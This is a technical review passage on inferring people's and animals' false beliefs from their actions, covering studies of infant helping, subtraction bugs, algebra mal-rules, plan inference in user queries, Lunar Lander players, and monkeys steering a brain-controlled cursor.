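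His method would be hard to extend to impossible actions, because a child shows that she has understood the goal by achieving it, and she can't do that if the dumbbell is a single piece of wood.

### Helping without a diagnosis

How a child helps an adult can show what goal the child inferred, even when the adult's method could never have worked. In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) gave twenty-four 18-month-olds ten situations in which a man was having trouble. For example, he dropped a marker on the floor and reached for it without success, or bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet with his hands full of magazines. In the control version of each situation he had no problem, for example because he had thrown the marker down on purpose. For each situation, 12 children saw the problem and 12 saw the control.

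In six of the ten situations, the children helped significantly more often when there was a problem, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. In 84% of cases they helped within the first ten seconds, without being asked, while the man was still looking only at the object and had not yet mentioned his problem.

Warneken and Tomasello also tested three young chimpanzees raised by humans. The chimpanzees reliably fetched objects that a familiar caretaker was reaching for, but did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes the goal easier to understand and makes it obvious what would help.

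One of the situations with the children comes close to a false belief about ability. A spoon fell through a hole into a box, and the man tried to grasp it through the hole, which was too small. He did not know that the box had a flap on the side. Children opened the box and got the spoon for him, but not when he had thrown it in deliberately.

The children did not conclude that the man had little interest in the spoon, as an observer might have done after assuming that he knew about the flap. They may have understood that he was unaware of it, or they may have noticed only that he wanted the spoon and that they could get it. Even a child who considered his beliefs could have thought either that he expected his hand to fit or that he doubted it but saw nothing better to try. The right way to help him is the same in each case.

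Older children can also learn about a task from someone else's failure. In *Social and Temperamental Influences on Children's Overestimation of Their Physical Abilities* (1997), six- and eight-year-olds watched another child succeed or fail at physical tasks, then judged whether they could do the tasks themselves. Those who had seen a failure were more cautious. They had learned something about the true dynamics without needing to judge whether the other child had expected to succeed.

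### Telling a false belief from its rivals

To find out whether observers attribute to an agent a false belief about their own ability, an experimenter would have to ask for a prediction that differs depending on how observers explain the agent's action. Suppose a woman stretches for a cup on a high shelf and fails to get it. The table lists five explanations and what each predicts if the situation changes.

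| Why she failed | A stool stands beside her | She hardly wants the cup | Nobody else is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wrongly thinks her arm is long enough | stretches | stretches | stretches |
| Her arm is long enough, but her hand slipped | stretches | stretches | stretches |
| She hasn't noticed a glass pane in front of the cup | stretches | stretches | stretches |
| She doubts she can reach it, but wants it badly | uses the stool | doesn't try | stretches |
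| She wants somebody to hand it to her | stretches | stretches | doesn't try |

The three changes single out the long-odds try and the request, but the first three explanations give the same predictions under all three. The experimenter can rule out a slip by putting the shelf well above anything the woman could touch and making sure the observer knows this. The experimenter can rule out the pane by letting the woman feel along the front of the shelf beforehand, which would correct a false belief about the state but would not tell her how long her arm is.

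The stool is especially informative. Suppose, for illustration, that the cup is worth 10 to the woman, stretching subtracts 1, and using the stool subtracts 3 but always works. She has time for only one attempt. Stretching is worth 8.5 to her if she thinks she has a 0.95 chance of reaching the cup, but only 1 if she thinks her chance is 0.2.

Without the stool, her only alternative is to leave the cup, which is worth 0. At β = 1, she is almost certain to stretch if she is confident and stretches with probability 0.73 if she is doubtful, so the stretch is only about 1.4 times as likely if she is confident. When the stool is there, using it is worth 7. She still stretches with probability 0.82 if she is confident, but with probability 0.0025 if she is doubtful. Her stretch then favours confidence by a factor of about 330, provided the observer knows that she has seen the stool and doesn't mind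 using it.

A toddler could express the corresponding prediction without words. The experimenter would first show the child that the shelf is too high for the woman. In one condition the woman has also found this out for herself, and in the other she hasn't. She then looks up at the cup, with the stool in plain view, but hasn't yet reached for it. A child who expects her to act on a false belief about her reach has a reason to push the stool towards her, whereas one who expects her to know the shelf is too high can leave her to fetch the stool herself.

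## Students and computer users whose plans contain invalid steps

A teacher who sets an equation knows that the student is trying to get x on its own, so an odd step must come from what the student believes about the rules, from poor planning or from carelessness. A student who thinks that a term keeps its sign when it crosses the equals sign is following a rule that an observer can write down. Her false belief is therefore easier to describe than a person's misjudgment of how far they can reach, which varies with posture and distance.

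### Bugs in subtraction

A pupil works out 52 − 27 and writes 35 because she subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. Another pupil writes 0 in any column where the top digit is smaller, and gets 30. The two pupils need different help because they are making different mistakes.

In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) wanted to explain why a student makes a mistake, not only to identify it. They represented a skill as a procedural network, in which larger procedures call on smaller ones. A systematic error, or "bug", is a faulty version of one of these procedures. An observer can run the faulty procedure on new problems and compare its answers with the student's, but some problems can't reveal the bug. For example, a student whose only bug is in borrowing still gets the correct answer to 57 −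 22, because the problem requires no borrowing.

Brown and VanLehn report that their group used two diagnostic programs, BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY, to analyse thousands of students and compile an extensive catalogue of subtraction bugs. They call the catalogue an ad hoc theory because they described the bugs in the most open-ended and powerful language they could find, and an extensional one because it explains a student's errors as a combination of already listed bugs. Twenty basic bugs give 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, but no combination includes a basic bug that nobody has listed.

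A theory that predicted bugs, the systematic errors students make, would not need such a list. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and Van Lehn try to derive these errors from the skill being learned. They propose that a student who lacks part of a procedure gets stuck and improvises. For example, a pupil who has never learned to borrow gets stuck at 2 − 7, and might carry on by writing 0 or by working out 7 − 2 instead.

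Derek Sleeman studied errors in basic algebra and called the invalid rules behind them "mal-rules". A mal-rule looks much like a correct rule but leads to an equation with a different solution.

### Inferring what a learner thinks the buttons do

In subtraction an observer can compare a pupil's answers with those that a bug would produce. A game or a virtual laboratory is harder to interpret because a learner takes many actions, and one that looks wrong by itself may be part of a sensible plan. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners’ knowledge from observed actions*, therefore used inverse planning. The goal is known, so the observer needs a posterior only over the believed dynamics D:

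P(D | actions, states) ∝ P(D) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, D), multiplied over all the learner's actions.

The observer computes each factor as a Boltzmann probability, as in the locked-door example, with D in place of the true dynamics. The prior P(D) can give more weight to common misconceptions.

Rafferty and colleagues tested the method with 25 people who learned to fly a simulated spaceship by pressing buttons. Each button either moved the ship at random or usually moved it in one direction. In some phases the learners pressed buttons and watched what happened. In six others they had to enter a series of presses that would take the ship to a given place. They could also record what they thought each button did, so the researchers could check the method's inferences. For the buttons that people used, the beliefs inferred as most probable matched their stated beliefs in 73% of the flight plans.

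Some flight plans do not show what the learner believes about the buttons. Suppose the ship has to go one square right and one square up, and the learner enters A, B. She may think that A means right and B means up, or the reverse. The plan is equally good under both beliefs, so it should not change their relative probability. If the target is two squares right and one up, and she enters A, A, B, the plan works only if A means right and B means up. In the ambiguous cases, Rafferty and colleagues found that their model tended to spread probability about equally over the beliefs that fitted. An observer who took only the most probable belief would sometimes report one belief when another was about as likely.

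They also applied the method to an educational game in which students play a microbe and buy mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive. The candidates for D were different beliefs about how many of each would be best. The data came from 127 students in seven schools playing the level that introduces sunlight. The inferred beliefs significantly predicted ability on a later test of the subject. Ability was highest among students whose inferred numbers were moderate, which makes sense because the game requires both parts but buying too many wastes resources. This is weaker evidence than the spaceship results, because nobody asked the students how many they thought they needed. A careful student might both play better and score better on the test, even if the program got her exact belief wrong.

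The full account, *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), reports two laboratory experiments in which the model inferred people's beliefs roughly as accurately as human observers did. Some of its remaining errors may therefore come from behaviour that is ambiguous to people too. Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, adds that feedback based on these inferences helped people learn more efficiently. It also describes a way to predict, before anyone plays a game, how much it will reveal about its players. In a concept-learning game, the best designs yielded up to twice as much information as an uninformed design.

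### An invalid step in an equation

*Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning* (Rafferty and Griffiths, 2014) extended the method to linear equations. The state is the current equation, and an action is a step such as moving a term, dividing by a coefficient or stopping. The modelled student receives a reward for stopping once x is isolated and a small penalty for every step. Six numbers, together called θ, describe the student's understanding, and five of them concern the errors in this table.

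| Skill | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a term | keeps its sign | 2x + 3 = 6 becomes 2x = 6 + 3 |
| Dividing by a coefficient | multiplies instead | 5x = 1 becomes x = 5 |
| Multiplying out brackets | multiplies only the first term | 4(x + 3) becomes 4x + 3 |
| Combining terms | combines unlike terms | 1 + 3x becomes 4x |
| Arithmetic | miscalculates | −3 + 5 + x becomes −2 + x |

The sixth number, β, measures how efficiently the student chooses her steps. Combining unlike terms differs from the other errors, which change the result of an action available to every student. This error adds an action, so a student either considers merging 1 and 3x or does not. An observer whose model contained only legal steps could not explain why a student merged them, just as an observer who leaves out blocked moves cannot explain why someone pushes on a locked door.

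Algebra differs from the locked door in another way, though. A door resists a push, but paper accepts any equation that the student writes on it. Her mistake is to believe that the new equation has the same solution as the old one, and nothing happens on the page to correct her. This changes where the evidence comes from. At the door, the true dynamics determined the next state, so the transition probabilities were the same for every candidate and dropped out. In algebra, the student's own understanding determines the next line, so those probabilities stay in. Rafferty and Griffiths, in *Interpreting Freeform Equation Solving*, give the likelihood of a worked solution as

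P(solution | θ) ∝ Π Σ P(next line | line, a, θ) P(a | line, θ),

with the product over the lines and the sum over the actions a that might have produced each new line. The sum is necessary because the observer sees the equations but not the actions between them.

An invalid step can come from a misconception or a slip. For example, a student solving 2x + 1 = 7 might write 2x = 8 instead of 2x = 6. She may have the misconception that the 1 keeps its sign when it moves to the other side, and have correctly added 7 + 1. Or she may have meant to subtract 1 from 7 and made an arithmetic slip.

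Consider three possible students, all of whom have decided to move the 1. One has the misconception and keeps the sign 80% of the time. Another knows the rule but forgets the minus 10% of the time. The last always handles signs correctly. Each of them also miscalculates 10% of the time, in which case she writes one of the ten whole numbers nearest to the right result, all equally likely. The probability of each line is then:

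| Next line | Misconception | Forgets signs | Only miscalculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x = 6 (correct) | 0.188 | 0.811 | 0.900 |
| 2x = 8 | 0.722 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| 2x = 5 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

For example, the entry 0.722 is 0.8 × 0.9 for keeping the sign and adding correctly, plus 0.2 × 0.01 for changing the sign and miscalculating 7 − 1 as 8.

If the observer starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the three students, the line 2x = 8 raises the probability of the misconception from 0.1 to 0.73. The line 2x = 5 is just as wrong, but it would leave that probability at 0.1 because all three students are equally likely to write it.

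The next equation helps distinguish the misconception from forgetfulness. If the student makes the same sign error again, the probability of the misconception rises to 0.96. If she gets the sign right, it falls to 0.38, and forgetting signs becomes the most likely explanation. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, since both are modeled as probabilities of making the same error. Rafferty and Griffiths use a probability because earlier research had found that students apply mal-rules inconsistently. An observer cannot tell from a single probability whether a student who keeps the sign half the time holds the false rule weakly or holds it only for certain kinds of equation.

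The prior for each error probability is a Beta(1, 3) distribution, which has a mean of 0.25 and favours the assumption that students know the rules. If the observer could identify every sign error with certainty, a student who made five errors in five attempts would have an estimated error probability of 0.67. A short worksheet can therefore reveal a misconception but not how firmly the student holds it.

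The model makes the odd assumption that the simulated student plans with the same transition function that produces her errors, so she takes her own chance of miscalculating into account. A real student who knew she might drop a minus sign would presumably check her work.

### Whether the diagnosis is right, and whether it helps

In simulations, where the true values are known, Rafferty and Griffiths found that the median error was below 0.1 for five of the six numbers and below 0.25 for the sixth, β. With real people, the program could interpret over 98% of the steps, and its estimates of arithmetic errors correlated with scores on a separate arithmetic worksheet. The worksheet independently checks the arithmetic estimates, but not those for the four mal-rules.

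Students' work is harder to interpret when they may write whatever they like. In *Interpreting Freeform Equation Solving*, 40 adults used either an interface that made them get each step right before continuing or one that let them enter any steps. Those with the free interface found it less frustrating, but they also wrote more lines that no single action in the model could explain, possibly because they did two or three steps at once. Someone who writes x = 3 directly below 2x + 1 = 7 has made no mistake, but an observer who expects one action per line cannot explain the step. Once Rafferty and Griffiths included sequences of actions as well, the model could explain a similar proportion of lines from each interface.

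In *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths tested whether diagnosing learners' weakest skills improves teaching. They recruited 200 adults and analysed the 164 who finished. Each participant attempted 24 equations, watched a short video about one skill and practised it, then attempted 24 more equations in a last session. The program assigned some participants their weakest skill and others a random one. On average, participants solved 12.4 equations before the lesson and 16.6 after it, but those taught their weakest skill did not improve reliably more than the rest.

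One explanation is that many people had no particular weakness to target. If an estimated proficiency of 0.85 counts as mastery, 35% of the participants had mastered all five of the skills that the lessons covered and 14% had mastered none. Among the remaining half, those who got a lesson on their weakest skill improved by 5.3 equations, and those who got a lesson on a random skill improved by 3.0. This is encouraging, but Rafferty and colleagues looked at this group after finding no overall difference, and with a cutoff of 0.9 the improvements are 4.2 and 2.7, a difference that is no longer significant at the 5% level. The cutoff may also count a skill as unmastered only because there is little evidence about it. If the prior was the same as in the earlier study, a skill that a student had never used would start with an estimated proficiency of 0.75 and would count as unmastered.

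The researchers later took the method beyond equations, to Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths (2019), in *Modeling students’ fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning*.

### A user who asks how to do something that won't help

Students reveal their false beliefs in the steps they write down, and computer users often reveal theirs when they ask for help. In an example from Martha Pollack's work on plan inference, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a file and asks how to set its permissions so that only faculty can read it. The adviser gives the command but adds that it will not keep Tom out, because he is the system manager and file permissions do not apply to him.

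This reply is harder to produce than it looks. In *A Model of Plan Inference that Distinguishes between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers*, Pollack (1986) criticised existing programs for assuming that the user and the program had the same beliefs about actions. Such a program would search its own rules for a way in which changing the permissions could keep Tom out. Because there is none, it could not connect the question with the goal. It might still supply the command, leaving the user to think that the file was safe.

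Pollack's solution was to treat having a plan as having certain beliefs and intentions, rather than a recipe that either works or does not. She developed this account further in *Plans as Complex Mental Attitudes* (1990). The user believes that she can change the permissions and that changing them will keep Tom out. She intends to change them, and to keep Tom out by doing so. She therefore has a plan, even though it will fail. The adviser can attribute these beliefs to her without sharing them, then compare them with his own to find the one that is false.

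The adviser's answer should depend on which of the user's beliefs is mistaken. If the system had no faculty-only setting, she would be wrong to think she could carry out the step. The adviser should then tell her so and suggest another way to protect the file, such as moving it to a password-protected directory. In the example with Tom, she can carry out the step, but it will not have the effect she expects.

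Even the explanation about the system manager assumes something about the user, because she could ask the same question with either of two false beliefs. She may know that Tom is the system manager but wrongly think that permissions apply to him, which is a false belief about what her action will do. Or she may know how permissions work but not know that Tom has been promoted, which is a false belief about the state. To correct the second mistake, the adviser needs to tell her that Tom is the system manager.

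Pollack also needed a way to generate beliefs that the adviser does not hold, and her approach starts from the adviser's own knowledge. The adviser believes that the permissions will keep a person out unless that person is the system manager. He can suppose that the user holds this belief without the exception, or that she thinks the person is not the system manager. This produces plausible mistakes without a catalogue of them, roughly as repair theory tries to do for subtraction. If no small change of this kind connects the question with the goal, the adviser has good reason to ask what the user means.

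Pollack built a small demonstration program, SPIRIT, that answered questions about computer mail. It showed that a program could use the distinction, but not how often real users make the kinds of mistakes it covered. Unlike Bayesian inverse planning, the approach also can't estimate which of two false beliefs is more likely when either would explain the question. Its advantage is that it gives the adviser an explicit statement of the user's false belief, which he can correct in a sentence, whereas an estimated error probability would not help someone who needs to protect a file right away.

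In *Epistemic Plan Recognition*, Shvo and colleagues (2020) generalized the separation between actor and observer using epistemic logic, a formal language for statements about what agents know and believe, including their beliefs about each other. The observer looks for a goal and a plan that make sense given the actor's beliefs, and can then check whether the plan would also work according to the observer's own beliefs.

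A plan that depends on another person can fail because the planner is wrong about what that person believes. Suppose the user renames her file, thinking that Tom will not know what it is called. She is right about what renaming does, but Tom has seen the new name, so her plan fails. A list of algebra mal-rules could not include this kind of mistake, because an equation has no beliefs for a student to be wrong about.

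### When the observer doesn't know the rules

Pollack's adviser could name the user's error because he knew how permissions worked. Observers can also lack this kind of knowledge. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2018) gives the example of a person lighting a gas burner. The person knows whether the burner requires pressing a spark button, but the observer doesn't.

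Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can work, and effects. Some preconditions and effects are certain and others only possible. If K of them are uncertain, there are 2^K complete versions of the rules, or 1,024 for ten and over a billion for thirty. To avoid checking every version, the observer optimistically assumes that possible preconditions do not have to hold and that possible helpful effects do occur. The observer then looks for landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in any plan for a goal.

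The landmarks for frying an egg might be a lit burner, a pan on the burner, oil in the pan and a broken egg. The landmarks for making tea might be a lit burner, a full kettle and tea in a cup. A person who has lit the burner and put a pan on it has reached two of the four landmarks for the egg and one of the three for tea, so the simpler of Pereira and Meneguzzi's two scores is 0.50 for the egg and 0.33 for tea. Their other score gives less weight to landmarks that several goals share. The lit burner is shared by both goals, so it counts as half a landmark, and the scores become 1.5/3.5 = 0.43 for the egg and 0.5/2.5 = 0.20 for tea. The score for tea falls further because the lit burner was the only evidence for it.

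Pereira and Meneguzzi tested these scores on standard planning problems with information removed, and report fast, accurate recognition at most levels of incompleteness. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) also covers observers who learn an approximate transition function from past observations.

The agent in this research has a complete and correct model, so its plan works. D and T are equal, so the observer's uncertainty about D is also uncertainty about T. This research doesn't cover a cook who doesn't know about the spark button. She turns the knob, the burner stays cold, and an observer who assumes she knows her cooker will look for an explanation in which turning the knob was enough.

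An observer who sees an apparently pointless action can therefore wrongly conclude that the agent has made a mistake, when he is the one who is misinformed, or wrongly assume that she knows something he doesn't. Watching what happens next often helps him tell who was wrong. If the burner lights without the spark button, the observer was wrong about the cooker, but if it stays cold and the cook looks puzzled, she was probably the one who was wrong. A program that handled both cases would need to keep the true rules separate from the observer's best guess at them and from the rules the agent believes.

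### The misconception nobody listed

BUGGY, the algebra tutor and the spaceship experiment all compare a learner's behaviour with a list of candidate explanations that somebody has supplied. A misconception missing from the list has a prior probability of zero, and no observed behaviour can raise it. The probabilities of the listed explanations still add up to 1, so the observer may become confident in a wrong diagnosis.

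Suppose a student deals with a coefficient by subtracting it. She gets x = 6 from 2x = 8, x = 6 from 3x = 9, and x = 8 from 4x = 12. The algebra model has rules for dividing by the coefficient and for mistakenly multiplying by it, which would give 16, 27 and 48, but it has no rule for subtracting it. The closest explanation available is that she divided and got the arithmetic wrong each time. The feedback program might then have given her the arithmetic lesson, which consists of a video and calculations followed by ordinary equations, even though she can already do the calculations.

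With the slips from the earlier example, a student who always divides has a probability of 0.01 of reaching each of these three wrong answers, and one in a million of reaching all of them. If the observer added a candidate who subtracts the coefficient 80% of the time and calculates correctly 90% of the time, that candidate's probability of reaching all three would be about 0.37. An observer who only compares the listed candidates will not notice that the best of them fits badly. Checking its fit as well would give the observer a reason to reread the student's working.

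A misconception that the model doesn't list can also look like poor planning. Rafferty and Griffiths note that a very low β may mean that the model fits the student badly, and Rafferty and colleagues add that it may mean the student often gives up. They did not use β to choose lessons.

Pollack's method of dropping conditions finds some mistakes that nobody has listed, but only those close to something the adviser already knows. It can't explain a user's belief that renaming a file encrypts it, because that belief involves more than a missing condition. An observer who learns a continuous model of the believed dynamics from behaviour needs no list of rules, but many models fit the same behaviour, so the observer needs other assumptions to choose between them.

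## Players who misjudge the physics of a lunar lander

In the computer game Lunar Lander, a player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Beginners often crash. The observer knows what they want and must infer what they believe about the spacecraft from how they fly it. A player can be wrong about gravity, engine power or the speed of the game by any amount, so the observer can't list the possible errors the way a teacher can list the common sign errors in algebra.

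Reddy and colleagues therefore fit the believed dynamics D directly to the player's behaviour. They assume the player plans well with D, and that the observer knows the true dynamics T and the reward function of each practice task. The learned D can then help the observer interpret or assist the player on tasks whose reward is unknown.

### From button presses to beliefs

An observer can learn how the lander really responds fairly easily, by recording each state, the button pressed and the next state, then fitting a rule that predicts the next state. This method doesn't work for D, because the record doesn't include the next state the player expected. The observer has to infer, from the states and presses alone, what result would have made each press worth choosing.

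The connection between beliefs and presses runs through the values of actions. For training task i, with known reward Rᵢ, these values satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ D(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ Vᵢ(s′)], summed over all next states s′, where

Vᵢ(s) = log Σ exp Qᵢ(s, a), summed over all actions a.

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The value V is "soft" because every action contributes to it, whereas an ordinary planner values a state by its best action alone. If a state's two actions are worth −4 and −6, its soft value is −3.87 instead of −4. The player then chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.

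Reddy and colleagues call their method inverse soft Q-learning. It searches for a single D, and a Q for each task, that make the observed presses as probable as possible:

minimise −Σ log P(a | s, Qᵢ) over all observed presses, subject to δᵢ(s, a) = 0 for every task, state and action.

Here δ is the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. This constraint allows a press to have a high value only if, under D, it leads to something good. Otherwise, the search could give a high value to whatever the player pressed without revealing anything about D. All the tasks share one D because the player has the same beliefs in each of them.

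The constraint δ = 0 is difficult to satisfy exactly, so Reddy and colleagues use the penalty method, which adds (ρ/2) Σ δ² to the quantity being minimised. In the study with human players, ρ was 0.002. An error of 4 in the value of one action would then add 0.016 to that quantity, while raising the probability of one observed press from 0.5 to 0.9 would reduce it by 0.59. An isolated inconsistency therefore has little effect, although errors in many states add up. One reviewer of the paper thought it clearer to present the two terms as competing with each other, since calling δ = 0 a constraint wrongly suggests that the errors disappear.

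A continuous game such as Lunar Lander has infinitely many states, so the program can check the equation only at a sample of them. Reddy and colleagues also simplify the sum over next states by making each candidate D predict a single next state for each action.

### Why one task is not enough

Suppose a player wants to reach the right-hand end of a corridor and presses button X in every square. She may press it because she believes X moves her one square to the right, or because she believes it takes her straight to the end. Reddy and colleagues warn that, with only one training task, the learned model D may predict the best possible next state for that task whatever the player's position and whichever button she presses. Her behaviour would then seem to make sense, but the observer would have learned nothing about what she thinks the buttons do.

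Now suppose she has to stop halfway along the corridor. She presses X when she is left of the target and Y when she is right of it. If she thought X went straight to the end, she would have no reason to press it to reach a square in between, so the observer can rule out that she believes this. The choice of tasks matters, because if the other target had been the left-hand end, the observer could not have ruled out that she thought X jumped to one end and Y to the other.

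Reddy and colleagues also try limiting D to effects that some available action really has. They call this the action intent prior:

D(s′ | s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a), summed over all actions b.

The function f gives the probability that a player who presses button a expects the effect that button b actually has. If she presses "left" expecting what "up" actually does, then f(up | left) = 1. In a grid of 49 squares with four buttons, the observer has to learn 784 numbers for f, compared with 9,604 for an unrestricted D.

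This works for a player who confuses the buttons but not for the visitor at the locked door. None of the visitor's actions opens the door, so under this prior the visitor cannot believe that one of them will. The prior makes learning easier partly by excluding the belief that an impossible action is possible.

Reddy and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated users in a 7 × 7 grid, where each square could be a target. One user mixed up the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, while another mixed them up differently depending on the square. The learned D became more accurate with more training tasks, and the consistent confusion was much easier to learn. The action intent prior helped with the consistent confusion but had mixed effects when the confusion varied.

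In another simulation, the user steered a moving point with arrow keys that controlled its acceleration. The user believed that the keys set the point's velocity directly and that it had no inertia, so the point overshot the target and swung back and forth around it, or left the screen. Reddy and colleagues based this mistake on the classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. After training on 49 tasks, the algorithm correctly recovered the user's belief, including the absence of inertia. These users were programs that chose actions almost exactly as the algorithm assumes, so the result shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not that people satisfy them.

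Knowing D also made it possible to infer rewards from misguided behaviour. In the grid, standard IRL failed to learn the right rewards when it assumed the user knew the true dynamics, but it succeeded with the learned D. A method that estimated rewards and dynamics simultaneously did better than chance but much worse than IRL with the learned D. Reddy and colleagues connect this result with a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Their own algorithm can in principle learn D without known rewards, but they found that the problem was usually too difficult without them.

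### Doing what the player expected

Once the program has an estimate of D, it can help the player without knowing where she wants to go. When she presses a, it works out what she expects to happen and instead carries out the action b whose real effect is most similar:

b = the action that minimises KL(D(· | s, a) ‖ T(· | s, b)).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose a player presses "left" expecting to move left, but "left" actually moves her down and "up" moves her left. The program carries out "up" instead, so she moves left.

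With the assistance on, the player sees what she expects, so she has no reason to revise her belief about the physics. If somebody switched it off, she would be as confused as before. This might not matter much to someone who operates the same device every day with the assistance on, but it would matter a great deal to a pilot who sometimes has to fly without it.

The method also can't help someone who expects an impossible outcome. If D assigns any probability to a state that none of the real actions can reach, the divergence is infinite for all of them, and the formula can't rank them. At the locked door, a helper could suggest the detour if the visitor wants to get to the other side, but having to know why the visitor wants the door open brings back the problem of inferring the goal.

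### Twelve players and a slower game

Twelve people with an average age of 24 took part in the human study. Each played 9 to 18 practice games, then 45 games with assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between players. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave the observer nine tasks with known rewards.

Seven settings govern the game's physics. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of them and estimated how well each explained the players' presses. The algorithm can learn continuous beliefs, but here it again chose from a list, this time one produced by random sampling rather than a teacher's experience. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, so they also varied speed alone and kept the rest at their true values.

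The players' behaviour made most sense in a game that ran more slowly than the real one. Slower games have weaker forces and gentler motion, and the players seemed to underestimate gravity. Assistance based on the learned D significantly raised their rate of successful landings and lowered their crash rate. The craft moved 30% more slowly on average, and the players switched between actions 84 times a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep it steady.

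Some people played with assistance first, so the program had not yet seen them play without it and used a D learned from earlier participants' unassisted games. When Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to each person's own unassisted games, they got the same result. This suggests that the players had similar problems, though a choice among 100 settings would probably miss small differences between them.

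The players also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
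| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All these differences were significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". The contrast between the top two rows is striking. With assistance, players felt much more strongly that the lander was doing what they intended, even though the program could replace their presses only in that condition. Assisted players were still well short of expert (last row).

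### False belief, slow reactions or a shortcut

Reddy and colleagues treat the players' improvement as evidence for the learned D, since nobody can check directly what a human player believes. But a craft that moves 30% more slowly might be easier for any beginner to land, whatever the beginner believes about gravity. The study compared assistance only with no assistance. A stronger test would have included a program that simply slowed the craft by the same amount, or one that used a deliberately wrong D. If either had helped as much, the better landings would be weak evidence about the players' beliefs.

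The ratings have the same weakness. A player may feel that the assisted lander does what she intended because it now matches her false idea of the physics, or because it is gentler and gives her time to correct her mistakes.

A reviewer raised a related doubt about the grid-world experiments, asking whether users who know the real dynamics might make bad moves only because they have to choose under time pressure. The users in the grid were programs, so slow reactions didn't affect them, but they may have affected the human players. With assistance, the players made 84 switches a minute, so they could press the buttons quickly enough, but they may not have been able to decide what to press as quickly in the faster game.

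Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest another alternative, that players who know the physics perfectly may find it too complicated to plan with and use a simplified model instead. D would still describe how such a player plans, but not what she believes. If asked, she might correctly explain how the lander works.

Suppose a lander is falling at 10 metres per second, and firing the engine reduces its speed by 5 metres per second every second. Stopping takes 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres, so the player has to fire at a height of 10 metres. A player who fires at 8 metres hits the ground at about 4.5 metres per second. She may have fired late because she thinks the engine slows the craft by 6.25 metres per second every second, because she knows the right figure but reacted 0.2 seconds late, or because she uses a rule of thumb, such as firing 0.8 seconds before impact.

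| Player | Falling at 10 m/s | Falling at 20 m/s | Falling at 10 m/s, game paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the engine and reacts at once | 10 m | 40 m | 10 m |
| Thinks the engine is stronger than it is | 8 m | 32 m | 8 m |
| Reacts 0.2 seconds late | 8 m | 36 m | 10 m |
| Uses the rule of thumb | 8 m | 16 m | 10 m |

The entries are the heights at which each player fires the engine, ignoring any change in speed during the delay. At 10 metres per second, all three mistakes give the same height. At 20 the heights differ, so an observer who has seen the player land at several speeds can begin to tell the mistakes apart. This requires the observer's model to include delays and shortcuts. Reddy and colleagues' model includes only D and random noise, so it would have to account for a consistent delay mostly through D. Another reviewer asked for a more principled way to combine wrong models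 with other departures from the best action.

In the last column, the game pauses while the player works out when to fire, and only the player with the false belief still gets the timing wrong. An observer could also freeze the game and ask players where the lander will be a second later if they fire the engine now. That comes closer to measuring the belief itself, because players do not have to choose or time an action.

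The best way to teach a player depends on the cause of their mistakes. A player who overestimates the engine needs to learn how strong it is. That would not help a player who reacts late or one who relies on a rule of thumb. Slower practice games would help the first of these more, and a better rule would help the second.

### Monkeys that steer a cursor

Five years before the lander study, *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration* (Golub, Chase and Yu, 2013) inferred what an animal believed about the dynamics of a brain-machine interface, which translates recorded brain activity into cursor movement. The inferred dynamics differed from the true ones and explained the animal's recorded commands significantly better. A longer study, *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* (Golub, Yu and Chase, 2015), examined how much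 of two rhesus monkeys' control error came from this difference.

The interface moved the cursor by a linear rule:

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ + b.

Here x is the cursor's position and velocity, and u is the activity of tens of neurons in the motor cortex. The experimenters chose A, B and b, so they knew the true dynamics exactly. To estimate the monkey's own version of these numbers, they assumed it always aimed straight at the target from where it thought the cursor was.

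The monkeys' brain activity took 100 or 133 milliseconds to respond to a new target, so their view of the cursor was always slightly out of date. Even so, their commands pointed most accurately at the target when traced from the cursor's current position, rather than from the last position they could have seen. The monkeys therefore seemed to use an internal model to predict how the cursor would move.

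The monkeys reached nearly every target, usually in less than a second. When the cursor took a roundabout route, their neural activity often looked as if they were steering straight at the target with a different cursor, one that behaved as the inferred model described. The model explained about 70% of the cursor error for one monkey and 59% for the other in trials that the researchers had not used to fit it.

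Golub and colleagues also tested two rival explanations for the errors. The monkeys might have been unable to produce the neural activity needed to move the cursor in certain directions. But the gaps between the directions they produced were typically less than a quarter of a degree, far smaller than the errors. The errors might also have come from noise that several neurons shared. But when the researchers simulated monkeys with correct beliefs and realistic noise, the simulated activity fitted the true dynamics better than the inferred model, the opposite of the result for the real monkeys.

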